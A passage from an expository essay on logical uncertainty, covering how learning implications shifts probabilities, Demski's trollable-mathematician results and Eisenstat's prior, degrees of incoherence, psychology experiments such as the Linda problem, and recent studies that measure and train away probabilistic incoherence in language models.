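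The reader could instead store one probability for each pair and treat the pairs as independent. This works until the same sentence appears in more than one pair. If A ⊆ B, B ⊆ C and A ⊆ C are independent and each have a probability of 1/2, the impossible case where the first two hold and the third doesn't gets a probability of 1/8. If the reader removes that case and rescales the rest, A ⊆ C rises to 0.57 and the other two fall to 0.43. This is the commenter's update for California applied to containments, and the probabilities change even though the reader has learned nothing new about A, B or C.

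## Does the order in which implications are learned matter?

The commenter's update for California treated two statements as independent and removed the case that the implication rules out. In the same 2018 debate, nostalgebraist wrote code to do this for longer chains, in which each statement implies the next. When three statements each started at a probability of 0.7, the last rose to 0.95. With five statements it rose to 0.99, and with ten to 0.99988.

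### The chain formula

Suppose there are n independent statements, each with probability p. If each implies the next, then all the statements after a true one are also true. Only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations of truth values are then possible, because the false statements must all come before the true ones.

Let r = p/(1 − p), the odds on a single statement. The combination in which every statement is false has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Making the last statement true multiplies this by r, making the last two true multiplies it by r², and so on. The surviving combinations therefore have probabilities in the proportions 1, r, r², …, rⁿ. The last statement is false only in the first of them, so after rescaling

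P(last statement) = 1 − 1/(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ).

For p = 0.7, r is 7/3, and the sum in the brackets is about 21.5 for three statements, 120 for five and 8,371 for ten. This reproduces nostalgebraist's figures. For p = 0.5, r is 1 and the formula becomes n/(n + 1).

| Statements in the chain | First, from 0.7 | Last, from 0.7 | First, from 0.5 | Last, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.953 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
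| 5 | 0.575 | 0.992 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.99988 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

nostalgebraist took the results from 0.5 to show that the growing confidence doesn't depend on an initial hunch. That's true, but the growth is much slower, and the last statement needs a chain of 99 to reach 0.99. From 0.3, it never gets above 3/7, however long the chain is.

The problem is worst when the starting probabilities are high, as they often are in everyday examples. "Los Angeles is a city in the US state of California in 2100" implies that California is a US state then, which implies that the US exists. If all three start at 0.98, just thinking of a city lowers the chance that the US won't exist from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 120,000.

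The order in which a finite list of implications is learned makes no difference to the final probabilities, because the same cases have been ruled out by the end. It does affect the probabilities along the way.

| What the person has learned | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Only that A implies B | 0.620 | 0.886 | 0.700 |
| Only that B implies C | 0.700 | 0.620 | 0.886 |
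| Both | 0.591 | 0.845 | 0.953 |

Halfway through learning the implications, the probability of B is 0.886 or 0.620, depending on which implication came first. In mathematics there are always more implications to learn, so people only ever have intermediate probabilities.

### What one implication does to the odds

Learning "C implies A" removes the cases in which C is true and A is false. Every case with A true survives, so A can't become less probable. Among the cases with A false, only those with C false survive, and their share is 1 − P(C | not A). The odds on A are therefore divided by that share:

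new odds on A = old odds on A / (1 − P(C | not A)).

The odds on A double if C had a probability of 1/2 given not A, but barely change if C was almost certainly false given not A. Ten such doublings, each from a new C that still has a probability of 1/2 given not A after the earlier lessons, take A from even odds to 1,024 to 1.

An implication in the other direction, "A implies D", lowers the probability of A. Learning it removes the cases where A is true and D is false, which multiplies the odds on A by P(D | A).

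Neither calculation is wrong if the person really had those probabilities. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, an assumption of set theory that most mathematicians accept. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who found the axiom plausible and the paradox absurd has a reason to trust the axiom less after seeing the proof that the axiom implies it.

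But whether the probability of A rises or falls depends on which implications a person learns. For each US state, there is a statement that implies the US will exist in 2100, so a person who goes through the states one at a time will raise the probability of A once for each of the fifty states. Somebody who instead lists consequences of the country's existence will lower it.

### Choosing which theorems to reveal

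By May 2016 Abram Demski had proved, in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, that someone who chooses which true theorems to show an agent can exploit this without limit. He calls such a person a troll. The simplest version of the result, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes four assumptions:

- A program can calculate the agent's credence in any sentence of arithmetic.
- The credences obey the rules of probability as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
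- No theorem of Peano arithmetic has credence 0.
- When the agent sees a proof of a theorem, it conditions on the theorem.

For any sentence x whose credence lies strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can find one series of theorems that brings this credence arbitrarily close to 0 and another that brings it arbitrarily close to 1.

To push x down, the troll needs a theorem t to which the agent gives a credence of at most 1/2 given x. If there were no such theorem, every theorem would have a credence above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence, whose negation is a theorem, would have a credence below 1/2. A program could then calculate any sentence's credence given x and output "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would always halt, and it would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. Logicians have proved that no program does this, even if it may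 give either answer for undecidable sentences.

The troll then proves "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one, and proving it at least halves the odds on x. To raise the odds on x, the troll finds a theorem s with a credence of at most 1/2 given not x and proves "not s implies x". This is a theorem because "not s" is false, and proving it at least doubles the odds.

After each lesson the agent still satisfies the assumptions, so the troll can continue. Ten lessons of the first kind lower even odds to 1 to 1,024 or less, and enough lessons of the second kind then raise them above 1,024 to 1. A credence that reached exactly 0 or 1 would be stuck there, but the credence in an undecidable sentence can't reach either value if the agent gives some credence to everything that truth tables allow.

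Everything the troll proves is true, and the agent can check every step. The swings in probability also affect sentences that someone later proves or refutes, so an agent can become almost certain of a sentence shortly before seeing its refutation.

Demski's main version concerns an agent that conditions on "t has a proof" instead of on t itself. He wanted the agent to respond to proofs in a way that its earlier self would have endorsed. The agent's credences must also be coherent with GLS, a provability logic in which whatever has a proof is true. The troll can then push x down if the agent is unsure whether "not x" has a proof, and up if it is unsure whether x has one. Demski proves that for some sentences both conditions hold forever. The troll can therefore insert extra theorems into any sequence of lessons to keep the credences in those sentences from ever settling.

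One reader asked whether the swings would stay small if every proof of "x implies t" came with a proof of "not x implies t". Together the two implications are equivalent to t, and learning both multiplies the odds on x by P(t | x)/P(t | not x). If t is independent of x, this ratio is 1 and the odds return to their original value. So for some theorems the implications can be learned in a harmless order, but there is no particular reason to expect a theorem prover to find proofs in such pairs.

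### Allowing for selected evidence

A natural reply is that the agent has made an elementary mistake about evidence. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a clever salesman who may say only true things about a box but may choose which ones to mention. When he mentions a fact, the buyer should consider both how likely the fact was and how likely the salesman was to mention it, given how he chooses.

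The commenter who defended the California update made the same point with a coin. Suppose it is equally likely to be fair or to land heads three-quarters of the time. Somebody tosses it ten times and reports six of the results, all heads. If the choice of which tosses to report had nothing to do with how they landed, the report favours the biased coin by 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and the probability that the coin is biased rises from 0.50 to 0.92. If the person reported every head and none of the tails, the other four tosses must have been tails, and the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.42.

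On this view, the agent should assign some probability to the hypothesis that someone is choosing the theorems to mislead it. As one-sided theorems accumulate, this hypothesis will come to dominate, and further theorems from the same source will have little effect. Demski reports a similar suggestion from a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about someone who picks which balls to show you from a ball pit. He said he hadn't found a good way to model it.

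His follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), gives a reason to doubt that there is one for agents of this kind. If the agent expects to see "x implies t", then its credence in that theorem given x is already close to 1, so learning the theorem multiplies the odds of x by a number close to 1. But the effects accumulate. The factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, yet the product of the first n is 1/(n + 1), which goes to 0. To be safe, the agent has to improve its predictions fast enough to keep the product above some positive number.

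Suppose the troll proves "x implies t" for every theorem t of Peano arithmetic. The product of the factors is then the agent's initial credence, given x, that all of these implications are true. If this were positive, a program that drew sentences at random according to the agent's credences would have some chance of producing a complete consistent theory of arithmetic. No program has any chance of doing that, even with access to random numbers. The product is therefore 0, and the credence in x falls towards 0.

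This troll doesn't need to know anything about the agent or search for theorems that surprise it. Its list can come from a short, predictable program, and the agent may have far more computing power than the troll. The agent can protect itself by proving each theorem before the troll does, as long as the troll doesn't influence which theorems the agent tries next.

That protection only moves the problem to the agent's own list of proofs, which also has an order. Demski says the troll personifies a bad order inside the agent's theorem prover, and that his main worry was whether mathematicians are trolling themselves. nostalgebraist raised the same worry in reply to the commenter. Even if nobody selects the theorems, an unlucky run can push a credence a long way in one direction. In a simple example, each new theorem is equally likely to double or halve the odds on x. After a hundred theorems,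 the odds will be beyond 1,000 to 1 one way or the other more than a third of the time.

The agent's present credence is the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. By a standard theorem of probability, an agent who revises only by conditioning should also be certain that its credences will settle down. But the argument about the simple troll shows that the agent gives probability 0 to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together. Its certainty therefore doesn't guarantee that its credences will settle given the sequence of theorems it will actually see.

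The reply is right about the coin, where we can work out how a person might have chosen the tosses. In mathematics, the reply would require the agent to predict what its own search will find, and the agent searches largely because it can't predict that.

### Giving up conditioning

A month after the follow-up, Demski questioned his own assumptions in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016). He had thought that an agent whose reaction to a proof differed from its earlier conditional credences would sometimes make plans that its earlier self rejected. This follows if the earlier self knows exactly how it will react to each proof and trusts the reaction. In mathematics, the earlier self usually doesn't know how it will react, because the reaction may involve more calculation than it can do yet.

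A weaker kind of trust is then enough. Conditional on its credence in x being 0.8 after more thought, the agent's credence in x now should be 0.8. Someone can have this kind of trust in what they will think after a week on a problem, even if they can't say today what they would conclude from each possible proof.

Logical inductors revise their prices without conditioning, and those prices converge whatever order the deductive process follows. Demski's hand-drawn *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) calls logical induction the gold standard for logical uncertainty, but examines whether an agent that conditions can do as well.

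### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found an agent of this kind, which Demski described in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). Its credences come from a modified version of Demski's 2012 prior, which builds a theory from randomly drawn sentences. The modified version rejects a sentence only if truth tables alone show that it contradicts the earlier ones. Each sentence is drawn from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability.

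Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence of draws as the order in which mathematicians prove things. If φ is the fifth theorem proved, the agent conditions on "the fifth draw was φ", which is more specific than "φ is true". The agent treats each theorem as a random draw from μ, whether or not it is one.

The credences then stay within fixed bounds. As long as the theorems so far leave x open, x could be the next draw, with a chance of at least μ(x), so the credence in x can't fall below μ(x). By the same argument, the credence in "not x" is at least μ(not x), so the credence in x can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). Both bounds depend only on μ, which stays the same whichever theorems are chosen.

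For example, suppose the only sentences are A, B₁ to B₁₀, their negations, and the ten implications "A implies B₁" to "A implies B₁₀", all equally likely to be drawn. A troll has proved the ten implications. If the agent had started with independent credences of 1/2 in A and each B and conditioned in the ordinary way, its odds on A would now be 1 to 1,024. Eisenstat's agent accepts A if it draws A before "not A" and before all ten of the sentences "not B₁" to "not B₁₀", which has a chance of 1 in 12. It can also accept A after drawing some of those ten negations, if it rejected them because it had already drawn the corresponding B. Its total credence in A is therefore about 1/11.

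The credences also converge, and their limits don't depend on the order in which the theorems are proved. For an undecidable sentence x, choose a finite list of sentences with enough of μ's weight that, with probability 0.99, the process draws x or "not x" before anything off the list. The sentences on the list have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so theorems eventually stop ruling combinations out. After that, a new theorem connecting x with some sentence off the list matters only if the process draws such a sentence before settling x, which has a probability of at most 0.01. The same argument works for any probability below 0.01, so the credence in x converges. Since the limits depend only on which theorems are eventually proved, two mathematicians who prove the same theorems in different orders end up with the same credences. If they eventually prove every theorem of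 Peano arithmetic, those credences are coherent in Gaifman's sense.

A program can calculate the agent's credences at any stage to whatever accuracy we like, but it may take a very long time, because testing a set of sentences by truth tables takes exponential time in general.

### What the fixed distribution leaves out

The bounds are loose for nearly every sentence. The values of μ add up to at most 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a value of 0.01 or above. A reader of the illustrated version pointed out that, for any margin, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still move across almost the whole range. This is awkward in arithmetic, where an infinite family of sentences may differ only in the number they mention. There seems to be no good reason to protect a few of them from these swings and not the rest.

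The agent also never learns how the theorems are chosen. A reply in the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* compares the agent to someone watching coloured blocks come out of a pit. After a long run of blue blocks, this person still expects the next block to come from the mixture they assumed at the start. Ignoring the run protects the agent from the troll, but the agent would also miss a real pattern.

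nostalgebraist's objection concerns how mathematicians actually become confident in a conjecture. Many of them think P = NP is unlikely because so many ways in which it could have been true have failed. Eisenstat's agent can't reason like this. In the small example, suppose somebody now proves B₁ to B₁₀. Each was a test that could have refuted A, and A has passed all ten. The only draws that can still settle A are A and "not A", which are equally likely, so its credence is 1/2. It would be 1/2 for a sentence that nobody had ever tested.

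The prior also misrepresents mathematics, in nostalgebraist's view, because what follows from the axioms is fixed in advance, not decided draw by draw as we look. nostalgebraist knew of no way to apply it, even approximately, to real decisions. These objections seem strong enough to rule it out as an account of how to weigh mathematical evidence. It still proves that an agent can condition on theorems without letting the order in which it learns them control its beliefs.

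In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel (2018) tried to let the agent learn from experience by adding a growing pool of randomly chosen programs. Each program accepts or rejects a list of sentences within a time limit. One program might check that the list never contains both a sentence and its negation, and another that it never contradicts anything a trusted calculator has printed. The agent discards any program that rejects the theorems already proved, runs over time, or would reject both a sentence and its negation as the next entry. When the remaining programs give different results for a new sentence, their combined weights determine the chance of accepting it.

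An agent of this kind could check some of a calculator's output and come to trust the rest, which Eisenstat's can't do. But Appel offered only informal arguments for most of its properties and soon found a gap in one of them. Some correct rules can end up forbidding both a sentence and its negation, because an earlier draw has already made a contradiction unavoidable. The agent would then discard the rule. Even before that, the agent would be nearly certain that a rule every theorem so far has obeyed will eventually stop applying.

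## Measuring and repairing incoherent probabilities

De Finetti's standard classifies credences only as coherent or incoherent, so the friend's answers of 0.98 for California and 0.95 for the US are no better than answers of 0.98 and 0.10 would be. Even rounding can make credences incoherent. If three outcomes are equally likely and a program rounds each probability to 0.33, the total is 0.99, and an opponent can make a Dutch book against the program. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) think rounding to ten decimal places is less bad than rounding to two, and they measure incoherence by degrees.

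### How large is the sure loss?

The friend's sure loss of 0.03 depends on the size of the bets, so it can't measure incoherence by itself. An opponent who makes both bets a hundred times larger wins 3. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide the sure loss by an amount they call the escrow, which reflects how much is at stake. The friend buys a bet on A, the statement about California, for 0.98 and sells a bet on B, the statement about the US, for 0.95.

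| What the escrow counts | Bet on A | Bet on B | Total | Sure loss divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most the friend can lose on each bet | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.029 |
| The most the opponent can lose on each bet | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.031 |
| The size of each bet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.015 |

The degree of incoherence is the highest ratio the opponent can reach by betting. For these two answers, the opponent reaches it with bets of equal size under all three escrows.

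The choice of escrow matters more when logic has already settled a statement. Someone who gives a contradiction a credence of 0.01 will pay 0.01 for a bet that can never pay out. The most they can lose is also what they are sure to lose, so dividing the sure loss by the maximum loss gives 1. A credence of 0.99 would also give 1. Dividing by the size of the bet instead gives 0.01 and 0.99. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the size of the bet for logic and mathematics, and point out that this version changes gradually as the credences change.

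This version also measures the distance from the friend's credences to the nearest coherent ones. The result is known, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose some coherent credences differ from the friend's by at most t on every statement. If those were the prices, the opponent's gain would average zero. Changing each price by at most t adds at most t per unit staked, so the opponent can't be sure of gaining more than t per unit. A standard theorem about two-player games shows that the opponent can always guarantee a gain of the smallest such t per unit. For 0.98 and 0.95, the smallest t is 0.015, which moves both answers to 0.965.

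The distance depends only on the worst mismatch, not on how many there are. Someone with ten unrelated pairs of answers like the friend's still has a degree of 0.015. If the opponent could stake up to 1 on every statement, the sure gain would be 0.03 for one pair and 0.30 for ten. These amounts also equal the total change needed to make the answers coherent. Both measures are valid, but they would rank people differently.

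### Degrees of incoherence about mathematics

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane apply the measure to Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi. They conclude that people who are unsure about mathematics are incoherent, and they use the degree of incoherence to help manage that uncertainty. They don't try to make a credence of 0.10 in "the digit is 7" coherent. In the 2019 talk, they object that Hacking, Garber and Gaifman didn't explain how someone who follows their weaker standards should make decisions.

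The degree of incoherence for a single mathematical statement is the difference between the credence and the truth value. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in the Riemann hypothesis has a degree of 0.1 if it follows from the axioms and 0.9 if its negation does. Someone who gives 0.10 to each of the ten possibilities for the digit of pi has a degree of 0.9, because the only coherent credences are 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others. Someone certain of a wrong digit has a degree of 1.

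For a purely mathematical statement, the degree of incoherence is just the size of the error. Nobody can calculate it without knowing whether the statement is true, and the sensible price for Savage's bet scores nearly as badly as a confident mistake. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how reasonable someone's credences are before the answer is known.

The approach is more useful for deciding how to reason while incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and a person gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.9. To work out how likely the third is if the second doesn't happen, the person can do what a coherent person would and divide 0.2 by 0.7, the total for the first and third, to get 0.29. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that this answer doesn't increase the person's rate of loss.

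An incoherent person can also learn a mathematical fact from data. If a point is chosen at random inside a circle, the chance that it lands in a square whose corners all touch the circle is 2/π, or about 0.6366. Someone who doesn't know this number might start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Their expected value is then 0.5, which is incoherent by 0.137 because 2/π is a constant. If 62 of the first 100 points land in the square, the usual rule for updating gives 63/102, or about 0.618, and the degree of incoherence falls to 0.019. As the points accumulate, it approaches zero with probability 1.

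I. J. Good had suggested a way to do this while staying coherent. An assistant hides the fact that the region is a square, so the statistician can treat its share of the circle as an ordinary unknown quantity. In the example from the talk, the assistant reports the results of 10¹⁶ points, and the statistician becomes more than 99.9 per cent sure that the sixth decimal of pi is 2. Seidenfeld and colleagues reply that the statistician would have to know exactly what the assistant should hide. Their own method needs no assistant, but it needs a random experiment whose results depend on the unknown fact, and nobody has one for the Riemann hypothesis.

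### A linear program for three events

When the implications are known, a computer can find the degree by linear programming, a method for making a quantity as large or small as possible subject to linear equations and inequalities. In the earlier example of the hidden whole number n, A is the statement that n is one more than a multiple of 3, B that it is two more, and C that n² is one more than a multiple of 3. Suppose a person gives A and B a credence of 0.4 each and C a credence of 0.6. Any two of these credences are coherent together, but all three are not. C is true exactly when A or B is, and A and B can't both be true, so C's credence should be the sum of theirs, 0.8.

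There are three possible cases: A and C are true, B and C are true, or all three are false. Write x, y and z for their probabilities. The credences are coherent if some x, y and z, none of them negative, satisfy

x + y + z = 1, x = 0.4, y = 0.4, x + y = 0.6.

No numbers do. To measure the failure, we let each credence be off by up to t and look for the smallest t that works:

- x, y and z are at least 0, and x + y + z = 1
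- x is between 0.4 − t and 0.4 + t
- y is between 0.4 − t and 0.4 + t
- x + y is between 0.6 − t and 0.6 + t

The limits on x and y make x + y at least 0.8 − 2t, and the last line makes it at most 0.6 + t. So t must be at least 0.2/3, or about 0.067. Setting x, y and z to 1/3 each reaches this value, so the nearest coherent credences are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets up the program from the opponent's side. The opponent chooses bets that maximize the worst-case gain, with sizes that add up to at most 1. Here the best choice is to sell a third of a bet on each of A and B, and to buy a third of a bet on C. The opponent collects (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.067, and the payouts cancel in every case.

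Computers solve these programs quickly if the list of cases is short, but each independent statement doubles the list. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set of probabilities that makes the credences coherent, but if a program could always find one quickly, P would equal NP. No fast general method is expected, because the problem includes the original NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of statements can all be true together. If a person is certain of every statement on the list, their credences are coherent exactly when the statements can all be true together.

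A program can still check every small group of statements, much as Gaifman required coherence only across a limited set of inferences. Dragonevskiy shows that for groups of any fixed size, the work grows only polynomially with the number of statements. But a conflict may involve more statements than the program checks together. For example, a program that checked only pairs would miss the incoherence in the credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

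### Repair by projection

Replacing incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones is called projection. The usual measure of distance is the sum of the squared changes, which gives exactly one nearest coherent set. For two statements with A ⊆ B, projection leaves the credences unchanged if A's is no higher than B's, and otherwise replaces both with their average. The friend's credences of 0.98 and 0.95 both become 0.965.

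This lowers the total squared error in every possible case, as shown in the section on weaker standards. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues, which guarantees that the error falls by at least the sum of the squared changes, here 0.015² + 0.015² = 0.00045. The error falls by exactly that amount if the two statements are both true or both false, and by about 0.030 if the US exists without California. The guarantee still holds if a program enforces only some of the true implications, so a partial repair cannot increase the total squared error.

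Moving only part of the way to the repair also helps. Halfway there, the friend's answers are 0.9725 and 0.9575, and the total error is lower in every possible case. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argued in 2017 that the benefits of coherence come in degrees, which gives people who will never be fully coherent a reason to get closer. But they have to move in the right direction. Answers of 0.10 and 0.09 have a degree of incoherence of only 0.005, compared with the friend's 0.015, but they are much less accurate if California and the US both last until 2100.

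Projection also lets the friend give more weight to the answer they considered more carefully, which Pettigrew's rule for learning an implication didn't allow. If a change to B counts nine times as much as a change to A, the nearest coherent credences are 0.953 for both. The guarantee then applies to error weighted the same way. The friend has to supply the weights, because the two numbers don't show how much thought went into each.

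Projection can't discover implications. If nobody tells the program that A implies B, it treats credences of 0.98 in A and 0.95 in B as coherent and returns them unchanged. If somebody supplies a false implication, the repair can make the credences less accurate. Projection also leaves credences of 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B unchanged, however wrong they are, because they are consistent with A implying B.

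Dragonevskiy tried projection on a small language model's answers to 206 pairs of factual statements. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent on pairs that worded one statement in two ways. The fall doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns squared error. For example, if a true statement gets 0.52 in one wording and 0.40 in the other, projection gives 0.46 for both. The total squared error falls from 0.590 to 0.583, but both probabilities are now below 0.5, so the model is wrong on both wordings instead of one.

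### What people do with an implication they know

The best-known experiments on incoherent judgments involve an obvious implication. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which can't be more probable because it implies the first.

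Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent still made the mistake.

These students knew that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, but it is less clear that they accepted that Linda therefore cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the correct argument and one based on how much Linda resembles a feminist, and 65 per cent found the second more convincing. People broke this rule less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When participants estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second a higher figure. Only 25 per cent did so when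 the questions asked how many of 100 men.

Another of their experiments is closer to the friend's mistake, because each person saw only one statement. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and gave an average of 2.2 per cent. The other group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and gave an average of 3.1 per cent. The earthquake suggests a way for the flood to happen that people asked only about floods may not think of, since nothing in their question brings California to mind.

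Nicole Cruz and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reasoning with Ifs and Ands and Ors*, found better agreement with coherence. One group of participants rated their confidence in separate statements, while another saw the statements arranged as inferences, for example from "A" to "A or B". The researchers allowed for some inferences being easy to get right by chance. If someone gives A a credence of 0.2, any answer from 0.2 to 1 is coherent for "A or B", so a random answer would pass 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if the credence in A is 0.9.

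Both groups were generally coherent more often than chance. With conditionals, this was true only if "if A, then B" meant the probability of B given A, not the material conditional. The exception was material like the Linda problem, where people remained incoherent even when they saw the statements as an explicit inference. Failing to notice a connection can therefore explain the flood estimates, but only part of the incoherence in the Linda problem at most.

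### Six nested events and two linked questions

Researchers can put the same questions to a language model, a program trained to predict text, with or without its earlier answers in view. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) wrote ten series of six nested events. In one series, the events were Russia controlling at least 70 per cent of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, at least 75 per cent, and so on up to 95. Each event contains the next, so the probabilities should never rise. They counted a series as a failure if any two of its six answers were in the wrong order. They used two further sets of ten scenarios to test whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 1, and whether two wordings of a question got the same answer.

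The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5. When each question went into a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule failed in more than half the scenarios. Gemini, for example, gave a probability of 0.60 to Russia holding at least 70 per cent of the region and 0.80 to it holding at least 75 per cent. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, failures across all three rules fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

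Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no shared set of beliefs to draw on in separate chats. If so, the models make the same mistake as the friend, failing to use an implication they could recognise. The conclusion is plausible, but the single-chat test for nested events is easy to pass. Every series runs from the widest event to the narrowest, so a model can succeed by never raising its answer, without working out which event contains which. A better test would shuffle the events.

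The separate-chat test has the opposite problem. Filbry and colleagues count failures but don't measure their size, arguing that an opponent can make any sure gain larger by raising the stakes. A reversal of 0.01 therefore counts as much as one of 0.20. The models' outputs are also partly random, so the same question can get a slightly different answer each time. If a model rated all six events about equally likely and its answers varied at random without ties, only one series in 720 would be in the right order.

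Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, looked for a less obvious kind of reversal, using questions that take two steps to answer. An invented example is "Which river flows through the town where this composer was born?" The second step alone names the town and asks only for the river. A model that can answer the full question should be able to answer this one too, so its confidence in the second step should be at least as high. They measured a Qwen reasoning model's confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed in meaning. In 31.0 per cent of cases, the model was more confident about the full question than about the second step.

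When the model instead stated its confidence as a number, only 4.9 per cent of cases failed. But it gave nearly everything a confidence close to certainty, which makes a reversal less likely. In another test, its stated confidences in different answers to the same question added up to about 6 on average, though only one of the answers could be right.

The 31 per cent is harder to interpret because, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge, a reversal may come from the model's beliefs or from measuring them by repeated sampling. If the model's usual answer to each question had an 80 per cent chance of coming up, then with 16 samples the full question would show more agreement about 41 per cent of the time by chance alone. But Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops in confidence were substantial, which chance explains less well.

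A coherent model can also fail this test. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the composer was born in Vienna, and knows that the Danube flows through Vienna. It will be about 95 per cent confident that "the Danube" answers the full question. If the composer was actually born in a small village, the second question names that village, and the model may not know which river is there. Its confidence drops because it was wrong about the birthplace, not because it missed or failed to apply an implication. The second step follows from the full question only for a model that already knows where the composer was born.

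### Incoherence as a training signal

Andrews proposes using the value of the linear program as a score for language models or as a penalty during training. A computer can generate events from a known list of cases, such as combinations of rain and sun in Boston and New York, ask the model for their probabilities, and calculate the largest sure loss without anyone knowing the actual weather. By de Finetti's theorem, the score is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the answers, so no further test of those answers could reveal incoherence. This mathematical guarantee applies to a finite set of answers, and Andrews stresses that a model with a perfect score could still give badly wrong probabilities. He reports no experiment of his own.

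Dragonevskiy presents both theorems and experiments. One theorem concerns a model that learns to predict text perfectly. Suppose half the text comes from an author who asserts a statement and half from an author who denies it. The first author wrote 80 per cent of the formal text, and the second wrote 80 per cent of the informal text. A perfect predictor gives the statement a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. An opponent can sell the predictor a bet on the statement at 0.8, buy the same bet back at 0.2, and gain 0.6 whether or not the statement is true. Training on more text of the same kind won't remove this inconsistency.

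The predictor isn't wrong about the text, because style is evidence of who is writing. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about the statement itself. This objection is fair if we treat the answers as the model's own beliefs, but the theorem describes an idealised collection of text and doesn't show how much of a real model's incoherence comes from treating style as evidence.

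Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median incoherence of small models was below 0.05, and in the first experiment all four models had a median of 0.024 or less. Dragonevskiy then found larger mismatches in the same data between question formats, such as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one. The next step was to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on factual questions, with an added penalty for incoherence. Compared with training on the questions alone, this nearly eliminated the incoherence between statements and their negations. It also roughly halved the mismatch between formats, but the results varied too much between runs to meet the standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. In two of the four runs, the model's answers no longer reflected which statements were true. One way this happened was that the model gave every statement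 a credence of 0.5, which is coherent for any statement and its negation.

The next experiment added a second penalty, for squared error on statements whose truth was already known. Later runs used this error penalty alone. The figures are averages over the training runs.

| Degree of incoherence between | Before training | Trained on facts only | With the error penalty | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
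| A statement and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

With both penalties, the model answered 84.8 per cent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent after training on facts only. The incoherence penalty accounts for the improvement between formats, while the error penalty by itself explains part of the improvement for negations. These results come from one author, Dragonevskiy, and have had no outside review. Dragonevskiy also kept the advance plans private instead of registering them.

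The training might have taught the models a particular phrase instead of how negation works. To check, Dragonevskiy tested a second model, Phi-3.5, on a Russian phrase for "it is false that" which was not used in its training. The model's incoherence on this phrase was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for a version trained only on facts. On the phrase used in training, its incoherence was almost exactly zero. Most of what the model learned therefore carries over to a new wording, though testing one phrase gives limited evidence.

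Some of the low scores in the first experiment were also less impressive than they looked. The 7-billion-parameter model had a median incoherence of 0.0001, but nearly all its credences were close to 0 or 1. A model with such credences can satisfy many of these checks and still be wrong about the facts.
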